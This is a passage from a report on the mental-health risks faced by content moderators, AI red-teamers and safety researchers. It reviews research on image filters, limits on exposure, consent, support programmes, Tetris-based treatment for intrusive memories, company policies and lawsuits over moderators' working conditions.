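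A team should therefore keep some hours for people to invent their own attacks. They may see the strangest and worst material during those hours, so that is when they need the most protection.

### Blurring and greyscale

Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) proposed in *But Who Protects the Moderators?* showing reviewers only what they need to judge an image correctly. Five research groups have tested ways to do this.

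Das and colleagues gave each crowdworker three pornographic, three violent and three harmless images. Some workers saw clear images and others saw images with a fixed blur. The rest could lift the blur with a slider, by clicking part of the image or by hovering over it.

In Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Google moderators reviewed real material as usual for two weeks, then in greyscale (76 people) or with it blurred (37 people) for another two.

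*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) tested five filters on 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. Three used AI to turn a photograph into a drawing or painting.

*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested six interventions on 280 crowdworkers who reviewed videos of car crashes.

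Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) randomly assigned 309 crowdworkers to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, unchanged, in greyscale, or with a fixed blur. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. In a second study, 365 people chose the format themselves.

| Study | Accuracy and speed | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points with a medium fixed blur and 27 with a strong one, but not significantly when people could lift the blur; speed did not differ significantly | Less expected exhaustion with hovering; more positive feelings with the slider; no difference in negative feelings |
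| Karunakaran and Ramakrishan | Moderators still caught the most violent images in greyscale; accuracy fell with blur | Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur; negative feelings did not change |
| Sarridis and colleagues | 97% could describe an image through the drawing filter, but only 7% through a full blur | Negative feelings were 30% lower with the drawing filter |
| Lee and colleagues | In interviews, people linked blur and a cartoon filter to lower accuracy, and pleasant videos between clips to slower work | Negative feelings rose significantly with blur and greyscale, but not with the cartoon filter or pleasant videos |
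| Lewitzka and Takarangi | Every group caught about 13.5 of the 14 clearest violations | Blur and greyscale did not improve mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories |

A blur that the viewer can't remove is a poor choice, because a strong one ruins accuracy and the milder one that Lewitzka and Takarangi used didn't improve people's mood. Their reassuring accuracy figures don't show that blurring is safe for tests, because they chose levels of blur at which people could still tell what was in the picture and excluded anyone who misjudged more than three of the 14 clearest violations.

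Blurring didn't help, possibly because viewers imagine what it hides. People who saw blurred images said they had tried hard to picture the details, though the researchers could not show that this caused the result.

Greyscale seems to reduce accuracy less, but it is doubtful whether it helps. Google's moderators felt better with it, but they had all worked with normal images first and may have guessed its purpose. In Lewitzka and Takarangi's second study, 68 per cent of those who chose greyscale said it lessened the impact of the images, yet people who chose altered images fared no better than those who didn't. Their randomised study is better evidence on mood, but viewing 32 images in an online task is very different from a moderator's working day.

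Letting people control the blur on each image looks more promising. Among participants who could lift the blur by hovering, 18 per cent agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by such work, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw clear images. But these percentages probably represent seven people out of 38 and 12 out of 30, who were imagining a full-time job after seeing nine pictures. Google's moderators could also lift the blur by hovering, and they found it irritating. Hovering may become very irritating over several hundred pictures, even if it is no trouble for nine.

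Participants in Sarridis and colleagues' study suggested that reviewers look at an AI-filtered version of an image before the original. A reviewer could then settle some cases without opening the original. The study did not test whether seeing the filtered version first makes the original easier to view, and a warning alone may not help. Lewitzka and Takarangi cite an experiment in which Instagram's warning screens made people anxious beforehand but did not soften their reactions. The style of the filter matters too, because some people compared the painting-style images to disturbing art.

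None of these experiments tested red-teamers or measured trauma symptoms over several months. For now, a company should let people turn greyscale and blur on or off for each item, and should not use these tools to justify longer hours.

People also need to be able to use altered images without being marked down. When Lewitzka and Takarangi let participants choose between altered and unaltered images, 70 per cent chose unaltered ones, and half of these said they wanted to judge accurately. A moderator with 30 seconds for each item and a target of 98 per cent accuracy has an even stronger reason to choose unaltered images. The company should allow extra time for altered images and let people check the original before a mistake counts against them.

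### Muted sound and text before images

According to Pendse and colleagues, moderators have said that sound makes material much more upsetting, and some watch videos muted in a small window. A review tool can start every video small and muted, with an automatic transcript beside it. The transcript will miss things such as a threatening tone or a scream off camera, so the reviewer needs to be able to turn the sound on. A red-teamer testing a voice model can't mute it if the harm lies in how the voice sounds. The evidence for muting comes from moderators' experience rather than an experiment.

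A reviewer can also read the caption, a user's complaint or a machine-written description before opening an image. Das and colleagues report that Facebook let moderators decide some cases from the text alone. This is safer for removing posts than for approving them, because a post whose caption breaks the rules can usually be removed without anyone viewing the image, but a harmless caption doesn't prove that the image is harmless. Someone may still have to look at an image if it could help the police find a child in danger.

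### Hours, rotation, breaks and pairing

No study has established how many hours of disturbing material are safe. Moderators exposed to it daily were more distressed than those exposed weekly, which favours fitting the material into fewer days. But people who worked with it for many hours without a break slept worse, which favours spreading it out. A team can take account of both findings by limiting harmful material to two or three days a week and dividing those days into sessions of less than an hour, with other work in between. These numbers are a judgement and have not been tested.

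Limiting testers' hours makes a test take longer. If the release date doesn't move and nobody hires more testers, people will either ignore the limit or skip part of the test.

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers with the right skills alternate between red-teaming and ordinary security work. They draw on research on social workers, who may suffer less compassion fatigue with a varied caseload. Zevo Health suggests keeping moderators on queues of similar content, so that the material startles them less. Teams can do both by rotating people between disturbing and harmless work while limiting each session to one kind of disturbing material. A tester who rotates off a topic for two weeks may forget which attacks almost worked, but good notes reduce this loss.

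Breaks help people stay accurate in long, dull tasks, but they may not undo the emotional effects of the material. *Awe versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) tested showing pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks to more than 300 experienced moderators, who were judging 200 invented posts. It concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the benefit. The experience was worse for people who had been moderators longer. Pleasant videos seemed to work better for Lee and colleagues' crowdworkers, perhaps because few had spent years in the job.

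Pairing two people to share responsibility for a difficult category could improve the test considerably. If each would catch 84 per cent of harmful outputs alone, and they made their mistakes independently, together they would catch 97 per cent. But both would have to read everything, which doubles the team's exposure. A compromise is for the second person to read only a written summary of the cases the first is unsure about, and open the original if the summary doesn't settle the question. This won't catch mistakes the first person made confidently. Nobody seems to have tested whether pairing reduces distress in moderators or red-teamers.

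### Two testers with the same 15 hours

Pendse and colleagues describe journalists who think of traumatic footage as being like radiation, with harm that depends on the dose. A red team may have no direct measure of its members' exposure, only a record of the hours they worked.

Suppose two red-teamers, Ana and Ben, each spend 15 hours a week on harmful material. The weights in this table are invented to show the method, and no study supports them.

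| Material | Invented weight per hour | Ana's hours | Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and rude replies | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Racist threats | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Graphic sexual violence | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Total hours | | 15 | 15 |
| Weighted exposure | | 21 | 81 |

The timesheet shows no difference between Ana and Ben, but Ben's weighted exposure is almost four times Ana's. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the totals would be 18 for Ana and 39 for Ben, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the weights, which are invented. But Ben's total is higher with any weights that rise with severity.

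If a manager cuts Ben's week to ten hours by removing his three hours of insults and two hours of threats, his hours fall by a third, but his weighted exposure falls only from 81 to 72. Removing two hours of sexual violence instead would leave him with 13 hours and a weighted exposure of 61. The manager would then have to find someone else for those two hours, automate them or accept a less thorough test.

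Testers can rate each session from 0 to 10 for how upsetting it was, and the team can use the average for each category as its weight. Someone whose ratings are much higher than the average needs a lower limit for that category. A company shouldn't copy the weights from its content rules, because those usually rank material by the harm it could do to the public. TaskUs' *Impact of Moderate Severity Content on Moderator Well Being*, for example, describes less severe content as posing no immediate explicit harm. Instructions for making a nerve agent are extremely dangerous but may be dull to read, while a photograph of a long-dead body may disturb the viewer for years without threatening anyone.

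### Consent before and after hiring

Applicants can't consent to "sensitive content" if nobody tells them what that means. The employer should describe the worst material that people in the job handled over the past year, how often it came up, and whether it was text, images or video with sound. Applicants can understand this description without seeing the worst examples. In Zevo Health's *Impact of Content Moderation Work on Cognitive and Emotional Wellbeing*, moderators said that detailed examples during recruitment had prepared them for their first exposure.

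Das and colleagues cite a 2020 report in *The Verge* that YouTube moderators had to sign a statement acknowledging that the job could give them PTSD. Such a statement documents the company's warning, but it doesn't reduce the moderators' exposure or let them refuse a topic later.

People also can't know in advance how they will react, so the employer should ask again after the first week and whenever the material changes, for example when a team moves from testing text to testing realistic video.

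Each tester should be able to mark every topic as "yes", "not at the moment" or "never", and change the answer at any time. If she stops mid-session, she should receive full pay for the shift and have other work available. The unfinished items shouldn't count against her quota or appear in her appraisal. A contractor paid per task should also be paid for a task she abandons, or she will lose money by stopping.

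The manager should check that enough people are willing to test each topic in the plan before work begins. If too few are, the company can bring in a specialist, delay that part of the test or state in the report that the topic received less testing. An opt-out system can push the worst topics onto people who don't feel able to refuse, much as one Chinese team gave all its pornography testing to women.

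### Testers who know the harm at first hand

People who have lived through a harm can be the best at finding it. Pendse and colleagues cite a red-teamer at the 2023 DEF CON event who said that attacks based on personal experience produced more interesting results. A woman who escaped a violent husband may see why a question about finding a family member's phone is dangerous, while a colleague rates the model's helpful answer as harmless. But testing that topic could also make her relive the abuse.

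If a company bars an employee from red-teaming work because of something that has happened to her, it loses her knowledge and treats her as fragile without asking her. Assigning her to the work because of her history would be worse, particularly if she had told a manager about it in confidence. The company should instead describe the role to the whole team and ask for volunteers, or hire an outside adviser who already does this kind of work. It should never ask staff to reveal what has happened to them.

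A volunteer can also contribute without carrying out hundreds of attacks. She could spend a day listing warning signs other testers would miss and explaining how an abuser might disguise his questions. A colleague could then run 300 prompts based on her list and send her descriptions of the 20 cases that were hardest to judge. She would see far less of the material, and the test would still use what she knows. The company should pay her as an expert for that day and let her stop halfway through.

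## Which kinds of support help

Some people will become distressed even if their company carefully limits what they see. The strongest evidence on how to help them comes from randomised trials of a short treatment for unwanted mental images, but the participants were mostly health-care workers and patients. The evidence on moderators comes from surveys and from one company's study of its own programme. There seems to be no published randomised trial of psychological support for moderators, red-teamers or AI safety researchers.

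### A resilience programme for moderators

The outsourcing company TaskUs runs resilience sessions for its content moderators during paid working hours. Coaches and licensed mental health professionals use games, role play and discussion to teach skills such as calming the body after a shock. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 of these moderators, almost all in Southeast Asia and India. All six authors worked for TaskUs.

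The paper's "18-month follow-up" refers to the whole period over which the surveys ran. Moderators had been in the job for about two months at their first survey and just under 14 months at their third, about a year later. Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the third survey, and the table gives the average scores of those 131.

| Measure (possible scores) | About 2 months | About 8 months | About 14 months |
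|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10–50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

All four measures got slightly worse. The changes in burnout, satisfaction and resilience over the whole period were small but statistically significant. The change in secondary traumatic stress, the programme's main target, was not significant, which Savio and colleagues take as a sign that the programme protects people. But the true average change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7, so secondary traumatic stress may have increased.

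The paper also concludes that burnout stays stable for at least the first six months of the programme, but this holds only for the 131 moderators who completed a third survey. Among all 311 moderators, burnout rose by 1.15 points between the first and second surveys, an increase that would very rarely occur by chance. The published averages imply that the 180 people without a third survey scored about 19.4 for burnout on the second survey, compared with 17.7 for the others. Some of the 180 had joined too late to complete a third survey, but others may have left because they were struggling. The sample also excludes people who left in their first few months, because it includes only moderators who completed at least two surveys.

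In the study, moderators who stayed at TaskUs for about a year did not get much worse on average. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the programme was the reason. TaskUs also tests applicants' psychological traits before hiring them, so its moderators may have been unusually resilient from the start.

Savio and colleagues argue that denying some moderators a programme that might protect them would be unethical. A company can avoid this by keeping its existing support for everyone and choosing at random which teams get a new programme first. Everyone receives the programme within a few months, and if the early teams do better while the others wait, it probably helps.

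### Why counselling can look useless when it works

In the open survey reported in *Content moderator coping strategies*, Spence, Martellozzo and DeMarco (2024) found that moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employer offered a wellbeing service. However, moderators who used the service were no less distressed than those who didn't. Similarly, moderators who felt able to talk to a manager were less distressed, but actually talking to one was not associated with lower distress.

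The services may not work, but a survey would show the same result if they worked well and more distressed people were more likely to use them. Suppose a company has 100 moderators who would score 20 on the CORE-10 without help and 100 who would score 6. Counselling lowers scores in the first group by five points and does nothing for the second. If 60 people from the first group and 40 from the second use it, the users will average 11.4 and everyone else 11.6. The survey would show almost no difference, even though counselling had helped 60 people a good deal.

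The researchers suggest that some services may be too generic for moderators. People may also attend without saying much. Moderators who worried about confidentiality may have done this, since they were about as likely as the others to use the service.

The link between lower distress and having a service available doesn't prove that the service helps, because an employer that pays for counselling may also set lower quotas and hire better managers.

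In the later survey of one company, Spence and DeMarco found fewer trauma symptoms among people who used the wellbeing service, but not significantly less distress. The link with trauma was fairly weak and one of several they tested, so it could be due to chance. Still, 61 per cent of the moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 per cent thought it had improved their mental health. A manager shouldn't close a service because its users look no healthier than other staff. It is more useful to compare the same people before and after they use it, ideally alongside people on a waiting list.

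Interviews with 11 people who had reviewed child sexual abuse material help to explain why moderators value colleagues so much (Spence, Harrison and colleagues, 2023, *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*). Colleagues already knew what the material was like, so moderators didn't have to protect them from it. Colleagues could also take over an image that someone else found too difficult. One moderator ran sessions of 30 minutes to an hour in which the team could talk about films or tell jokes but not mention work.

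The same moderators liked having therapy but held back with therapists who had no experience with such material, for fear of traumatising them. Most wanted specialists, and they preferred compulsory individual sessions to a service they had to ask for. Pendse and colleagues point out that other moderators would rather not relive the material at all, and suggest writing exercises or other activities that don't require them to describe it.

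A company can accommodate both groups by booking everyone regular appointments with a specialist and letting people cancel them or talk about something else. That way, nobody has to single themselves out as needing help. Regular check-ups also seem acceptable to people in similar jobs. In *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles*, 18 criminal justice staff said that a psychological assessment every six months was helpful.

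### Tetris for unwanted images

The most promising treatment for moderators who can't get an image out of their heads involves briefly recalling the image and then playing a visually demanding computer game. Unwanted memories of traumatic events are usually pictures, and people have a limited capacity to hold and manipulate pictures in their minds. The game competes with the memory for that capacity, which researchers think makes the memory less likely to come back uninvited.

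Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues (2026), in *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories*, tested a digital treatment on 99 British health-care workers who, at least three times a week, had unwanted memories of traumatic events at work. The researchers randomly assigned 40 to the treatment, 39 to a session of similar length about Mozart, and 20 to their usual care.

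People in the treatment group had a one-hour video call with a trained guide, who did not need a mental health qualification. They listed their unwanted memories, chose one and brought it briefly to mind. Then they played Tetris for 20 minutes, mentally rotating the upcoming blocks to plan where each would go. Afterwards they could repeat the exercise alone, and did so about seven times on average. The Mozart group heard a podcast about the composer and listened to his music for 20 minutes.

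| Median number of unwanted memories in a week | Tetris treatment | Mozart | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 11.5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Week 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Week 12 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Week 24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Participants' expectations alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because the Mozart group expected more from their sessions than the Tetris group did. The treatment also reduced other PTSD symptoms. It worked even though half the participants said traumatic events were a continuing part of their job, which matters for moderators because they may have to go back to the queue the next day.

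The main weakness is missing data. Fourteen of the 40 people in the Tetris group recorded nothing in week 4, compared with eight in the Mozart group and one in usual care. If those 14 gave up because the treatment wasn't helping, the results overstate its benefit. The researchers found an even stronger effect when they filled the gaps with each group's average, but that method assumes the people who recorded nothing did as well as the others.

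Other trials had similar results. In *Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing task intervention*, 86 intensive care staff received the treatment either at once or after a delay. In the fourth week, those who had received it had a median of one unwanted memory, while those still waiting had ten. Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma*, combined five trials with 359 people, not including the one by Beckenstrom and colleagues. The treatment reduced unwanted memories by about seven a week, with a plausible range of four to ten. But two trials the reviewers could not include in this calculation, one of them in people with long-standing PTSD, found no benefit. The reviewers call the treatment promising rather than established.

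According to *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task*, playing Tetris without the rest of the procedure shouldn't be expected to reduce unwanted memories, so a games console in the break room is not a substitute. Word-based tasks may even increase these memories, which makes a crossword a poor replacement.

The treatment should suit moderators and image red-teamers best, because their unwanted memories are often pictures. It is less likely to help a researcher who fears extinction or a tester who is ashamed of what she wrote. It also won't improve bad working conditions. Beckenstrom and colleagues found lower burnout after four weeks, but the difference had almost disappeared by week 12.

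### What red-teamers can borrow from other professions

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers adopt two routines that actors use to leave a role behind after a performance. In de-roling, an actor does something that reminds her who she is apart from the character. In debriefing, the cast discuss how it felt to play their parts. A red-teamer could de-role by keeping a separate computer profile for the attacker, logging out of it at the end of the session and moving to another room. She could then spend ten minutes with a teammate, discussing how it felt to succeed with a cruel prompt as well as which prompts worked.

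Some actors think of their character as a friend and borrow certain traits from them. A red-teamer playing a child abuser probably won't want to think of him as a friend, but she can still think of him as a separate person. This may help if she has begun to worry that her talent for the work reveals something bad about her.

Therapists usually have supervision, regular meetings with an experienced colleague to discuss their cases and their reactions to them. A red team could arrange the same with a senior tester who has no say in anyone's appraisal. Therapists who treat abused children also draw strength from seeing each case as part of a wider effort against abuse. Pendse and colleagues think red-teamers could see their work in a similar way, but red-teamers won't find this convincing if the company never fixes the problems they find.

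Conflict photographers and journalists who handle violent footage often write themselves a procedure. Before a session they may ask a colleague what the material is like, picture themselves coping with it, or imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. They also list their early signs of strain, such as drinking more, missing deadlines, crying easily, doubting the point of journalism or feeling sick. A red-teamer can make her own list in half an hour and ask a colleague to tell her if any appear.

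These routines need few resources and are probably harmless, but the case for them is based on tradition and professional advice. Pendse and colleagues say researchers could test them in randomised trials with red-teamers. Until someone does, a team should offer them as options and drop any that people find silly.

An actor's debriefing is different from psychological debriefing, a single session soon after a traumatic event in which people go over what happened and how they reacted. Employers once used it widely after disasters and accidents. Allahim and colleagues report that it may make some people worse, and that most early psychological treatments have failed to prevent PTSD. People may not be ready to relive the event, and in a group they also have to hear everyone else's account.

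If a moderator has just seen footage of a murder, her manager shouldn't gather the team and ask everyone to describe it. He should take her off the queue, ask what she needs, make sure she gets home safely and check on her over the following weeks. She can talk about it if she wants to. The Tetris treatment also starts with a single guided session, but the person recalls the image only briefly and doesn't have to describe it.

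### Therapy and coaching for safety researchers

A safety researcher who can't stop thinking about work may need to change habits rather than recover from a trauma. Cognitive behavioural therapy is a sensible choice for this, and some people prefer to do it in a group. Each week members learn an exercise, such as waiting when they feel the urge to check the news, then practise it and report back. A group is cheaper than individual therapy and may make people feel less alone, but it suits people with chronic strain better than those with severe depression.

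Rethink Wellbeing runs online groups of this kind for people in effective altruism and lists higher productivity as one of the benefits. A provider's figures about its own participants can overstate the benefit, because people tend to sign up when things are going badly. Suppose a researcher usually manages 30 productive hours a week but joins during a month when she manages only 25. If she returns to normal by the end of the course, her productivity will have risen by 20 per cent even if the course did nothing. Participants also know what the organisers hope to hear, which may affect what they report. Rethink Wellbeing would have to compare participants with similar people on a waiting list to find out how much of a gain the groups cause.

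Coaching is useful when the problem is practical, such as too many projects or a manager who changes his mind every week. A coach can also help someone who feels guilty about resting, perhaps by pointing out, as Greenberg did for 80,000 Hours, that Olympic athletes take days off because they want to win. But many coaches have no clinical training, so they need a clear rule for when to send a client to a doctor.

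Many fellowships also have a community health manager, who deals with conflicts and helps people who are lonely or struggling. The manager can notice when someone stops coming to lunch and help them find a therapist. But these managers are not usually counsellors, and they often have too little time to learn about problems before they become serious.

A therapist who knows the field doesn't need to spend sessions learning what alignment is, and is less likely to treat a client's fear as absurd. But one who shares all of the field's assumptions may not question a 70-hour week. The best choice may be someone who has treated several safety researchers but isn't part of their social circle.

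*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposes resilience sessions in fellowships, regular support within organisations and free services for everyone in the field. Its guess for the total cost is about $300,000. At $150 a session, that would pay for 2,000 sessions, or roughly one for each fellowship place that organisers expected to offer in 2026. The field would need a much larger budget to give everyone who is struggling a full course of therapy.

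The post also recommends helping newcomers see that some of the most frightening scenarios require many separate things to go wrong. A therapist who tries this with an experienced researcher may only annoy her. It could work better with someone who has recently started reading about extinction risk, especially if the explanation comes from a colleague who takes the risk seriously.

### What staff may tell a therapist

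Therapy works badly if clients can't discuss what upset them. Some of the moderators whom Spence and colleagues interviewed weren't sure what their non-disclosure agreements allowed them to tell friends and family. The same question applies to therapists, and a cautious employee may decide to say nothing. Safety researchers who find a dangerous capability may also stay silent because they think even a rough description could help someone misuse it.

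Therapists usually don't need to know the confidential details. An evaluator can say, "I found out that a system can do something that could kill a lot of people, and I can't tell my husband," without naming the model or explaining the method. A chat reviewer can say that she escalated a case too late without giving the user's name. Pendse and colleagues suggest that non-disclosure agreements may not cover feelings at all. Employers should still confirm in writing that workers can discuss their feelings in therapy, because a worker could lose her job if she is wrong about what the agreement allows.

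The statement should say that staff can tell a licensed clinician anything about their health, how the work affects them and what kind of material they handle. It can exclude technical details that therapists don't need, such as the wording of an attack that still works. For staff who would struggle to discuss their distress without revealing confidential information, the company can pay for a few outside therapists who have signed their own confidentiality agreements. The Tetris treatment may also help, because people can do it without revealing what is in the image.

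Staff also need to know what the therapist will tell their employer. In 2019 The Intercept reported on an internal letter claiming that trauma counsellors had been pressured to reveal confidential information about Facebook moderators. A company can reduce staff's fear of such disclosures by having an outside provider keep all names, notes and attendance records to itself. At the first session, the therapist should explain the exceptions to confidentiality, such as an immediate danger to someone's life, because the rules differ between countries.

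### Help from people who control jobs and grants

A written promise of confidentiality gives less protection if the person offering help also decides who gets hired. In a small field, the same person might run a fellowship, organise its support group and advise a funder on next year's grants. A researcher with three months of funding left would be unwise to tell him that she has panic attacks. He may intend to keep it to himself, but he can't forget it when someone asks whether she is ready to lead a project.

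If a researcher relies for support on friends who are also her housemates and co-authors, she can't easily complain to them about one another. The group may also come to treat odd or unhealthy behaviour as normal because nobody from outside sees it.

Anyone who provides support should have no part in hiring, appraisals, references or grants. A funder can pay a clinic for a block of sessions and receive an invoice that shows only how many sessions people used. Fellowships should let people go straight to an outside therapist without asking the community health manager. They should also keep paying for sessions for a few months after the fellowship ends, so that fellows don't lose their therapist and their income at the same time.

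### Which response to try first

A colleague or manager can get help for someone without first deciding what is wrong. If a life may be in danger, the right response is to call the emergency services and stay with the person until help arrives. The other responses in the table are practical judgements based on the evidence for each kind of support, and a clinician's advice should override them.

| What the person or a colleague notices | First response | When to get clinical care |
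|---|---|---|
| A plan or intention to die or to hurt someone | Stay with the person and call the emergency services | Immediately |
| Thoughts of suicide without a plan | Ask about them directly and contact a clinician or crisis line together | The same day |
| Hearing voices, severe confusion, or hardly sleeping for several nights while feeling full of energy | Stop work and stay with the person | The same day |
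| Repeated panic attacks | Stop work with disturbing material | Within days; call the emergency services for new chest pain or serious trouble breathing |
| Low mood or loss of interest on most days for two weeks | Help the person book a doctor's appointment | Within a week |
| Unwanted images, nightmares or avoidance | Stop work with that kind of material and offer a trauma specialist, who can advise on the Tetris treatment | Within a week if they disrupt sleep, work or family life; within a month if they continue at all |
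| Drinking more, or feeling numb outside work | Offer a private appointment and a break from the material | Within a week if the person can't cut down; urgently if stopping causes shaking, confusion or a seizure |
| An attacker's words or ideas that linger after red-teaming | Pause role play and try a routine for leaving the role | If they last more than two weeks or feel out of the person's control |
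| Lasting guilt or shame about something at work | Arrange a talk with a trusted colleague and get a proper answer from whoever made the decision | If self-blame lasts more than a few weeks |
| Constant news checking or inability to rest | Agree fixed times for news and rest, and offer coaching or group therapy | If worry disrupts sleep or work on most days |
| Exhaustion and cynicism about the job | Reduce the workload before offering a course on resilience | Within two weeks, to check for depression or a physical illness |

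## What employers do and what the law requires

A worker who needs a trauma specialist depends on her employer to pay for one, or on a court to order it to. Several AI companies have promised mental health support to people who test their models or moderate content, but few of these promises are detailed enough for a worker to rely on. Many of the people who see the worst material work for contractors that could lose their main client or close.

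### What the companies have promised

In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI acknowledges that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. The paper calls mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent "crucial". It is about outside experts, so its advice covers people who aren't OpenAI employees.

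But this advice takes up only a few lines in a paper about how to design tests, and it doesn't describe what OpenAI gives its testers. Ahmad and colleagues don't specify how many counselling sessions a tester can have, whether they continue after the project, or what counts as fair pay. They also give no figures on testers' distress.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published more detail, but only about the crowdworkers in their 2022 research projects. Microsoft's 2025 paper on lessons from red-teaming 100 AI products recommends letting testers step away from disturbing material and giving them mental health resources.

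A Meta spokesperson said that the company's contracts with the outside firms that employ its moderators set out expectations about counselling, training and fair pay (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Moderators can also blur graphic content or turn it black and white.

| Company | Who the statement covers | What it offers or recommends | Wellbeing results alongside it |
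|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside red-teamers | Mental health resources, fair pay, informed consent | None |
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers in one project | Warnings, choice of topics, minimum pay | Reviewers' mood scores |
| Google DeepMind | Crowdworkers in one project | Freedom to turn down topics or skip conversations | Survey of harm to wellbeing |
| Microsoft | Red-teamers, with no separate terms for contractors | Freedom to step away, mental health resources | None |
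| Meta | Moderators at outside firms | Counselling, training, fair pay, blur and greyscale | None |

The only wellbeing figures in the table come from people who did short research tasks. A company could fill this gap without exposing trade secrets by publishing each year how many people handled disturbing material, how many of them worked for contractors, how long they waited for a first counselling appointment, and what share scored above a clinical cut-off.

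Staff at the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants and get the sick pay and leave that come with government employment. These benefits help people who are already ill, as some of the institute's staff reportedly were in 2026, but they are not designed to protect evaluators from intense testing or frightening results.

### What workers in Nairobi describe

Sama, whose workers labelled toxic text for OpenAI, also moderated content for Meta in Nairobi until 2023 and labelled data for Meta until 2026. In court papers, former Sama workers describe conditions that seem to conflict with Meta's stated expectations.

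*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that on his first day, one moderator watched footage of militants making five men dig their own graves and then killing them. He said nobody at his interview had warned him what he would see. A labeller said he was given a non-disclosure agreement to sign when he protested about being assigned only sexual material. If these accounts are accurate, neither man could have given informed consent.

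Other documents in the case include a schedule that gave staff 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for wellbeing in a seven-hour day. By January 2026 the working day had grown to eight hours and 26 minutes, and the break had fallen to 30 minutes. Odongo (2026) adds in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that moderators at first had 70 seconds to review each item and later had 50.

Meta, Sama and another contractor, Majorel, deny the workers' claims and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health. Both sides have a financial interest in being believed. A court can check a schedule or an insurance policy more easily than the quality of counselling, so such documents may be the most useful evidence.

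Workers elsewhere also report a lack of support, including the red-teamers in China, whose companies mostly offered none. But the Nairobi accounts come from workers who are suing, and satisfied workers had no reason to file court papers. The accounts therefore show what can go wrong under an outsourcing contract but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### How outsourcing splits responsibility

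When an AI company outsources moderation, it usually decides what material moderators see, which software they use and how accurate they must be. The contractor hires and pays the moderators and provides their counselling, using the fee the AI company has agreed to pay. The moderators have a contract only with the contractor.

Suppose a moderator has 50 seconds to review each video and asks for 20 more so that she can watch it muted first. Her supervisor says that the client sets the target, and the client says that the contractor is her employer. Both may be right, but she doesn't get the extra time.

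The same split affects health cover. According to their court papers, the Nairobi moderators had medical cover of around 50,000 Kenyan shillings, or 75,000 for some, and earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators in other countries. At the exchange rate Odongo uses, 50,000 shillings is about $390, roughly a month's full-time wages for the Nairobi moderators. That might pay for a few appointments but not for long treatment of PTSD.

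Red-teaming may also be moving from company employees to data-work vendors, often overseas. Gillespie and colleagues describe growing efforts to make this shift and warn that protections become harder to enforce when companies divide work among people in many countries. Employees have more secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. Some outside experts receive prestige or free use of a model instead of money, and they get no health insurance.

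Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could copy American screen actors, who also move from one short project to the next. Actors can qualify for health insurance through their union by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days, which don't have to be consecutive. Under a similar rule, a red-teamer who worked 30 days for each of four companies would qualify, even if none of them treated her as permanent staff. A union could also negotiate a minimum of paid time for red-teamers to step out of the attacker's role.

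Outsourcing also makes jobs less secure, because one client's decision can end hundreds of them. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract with Sama, which issued layoff notices affecting 1,108 people, WHIO reports. Sama promised them counselling and help with the transition, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Seven months later Sama was closing. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports from a letter to creditors that it was selling its assets.

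Outsourced workers can lose the counselling they were promised if the company that promised it closes. An AI company that wants to protect them should therefore pay an independent clinic directly, under an agreement that covers treatment for at least a year or two after the contract ends. It should also let workers complain to it without going through their supervisor, and let an outside auditor compare the promised breaks with the actual schedule.

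### The main court cases

| Case | Main claims | Outcome or latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators against Facebook, California | Failure to protect them from trauma | $52 million settlement in 2020 |
| Daniel Motaung against Meta and Sama, Kenya | Poor mental health support, human trafficking, union busting | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |
| About 185 moderators against Meta, Sama and Majorel, Kenya | Unfair dismissal, discriminatory hiring, psychological harm | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |
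| Thirty former Sama workers against Meta and Sama, Kenya | Exploitation, invalid non-disclosure agreements | New suit, reported in August 2026 |
| A moderator in Barcelona | Mental illness caused by work | Court agreed in January 2024 |
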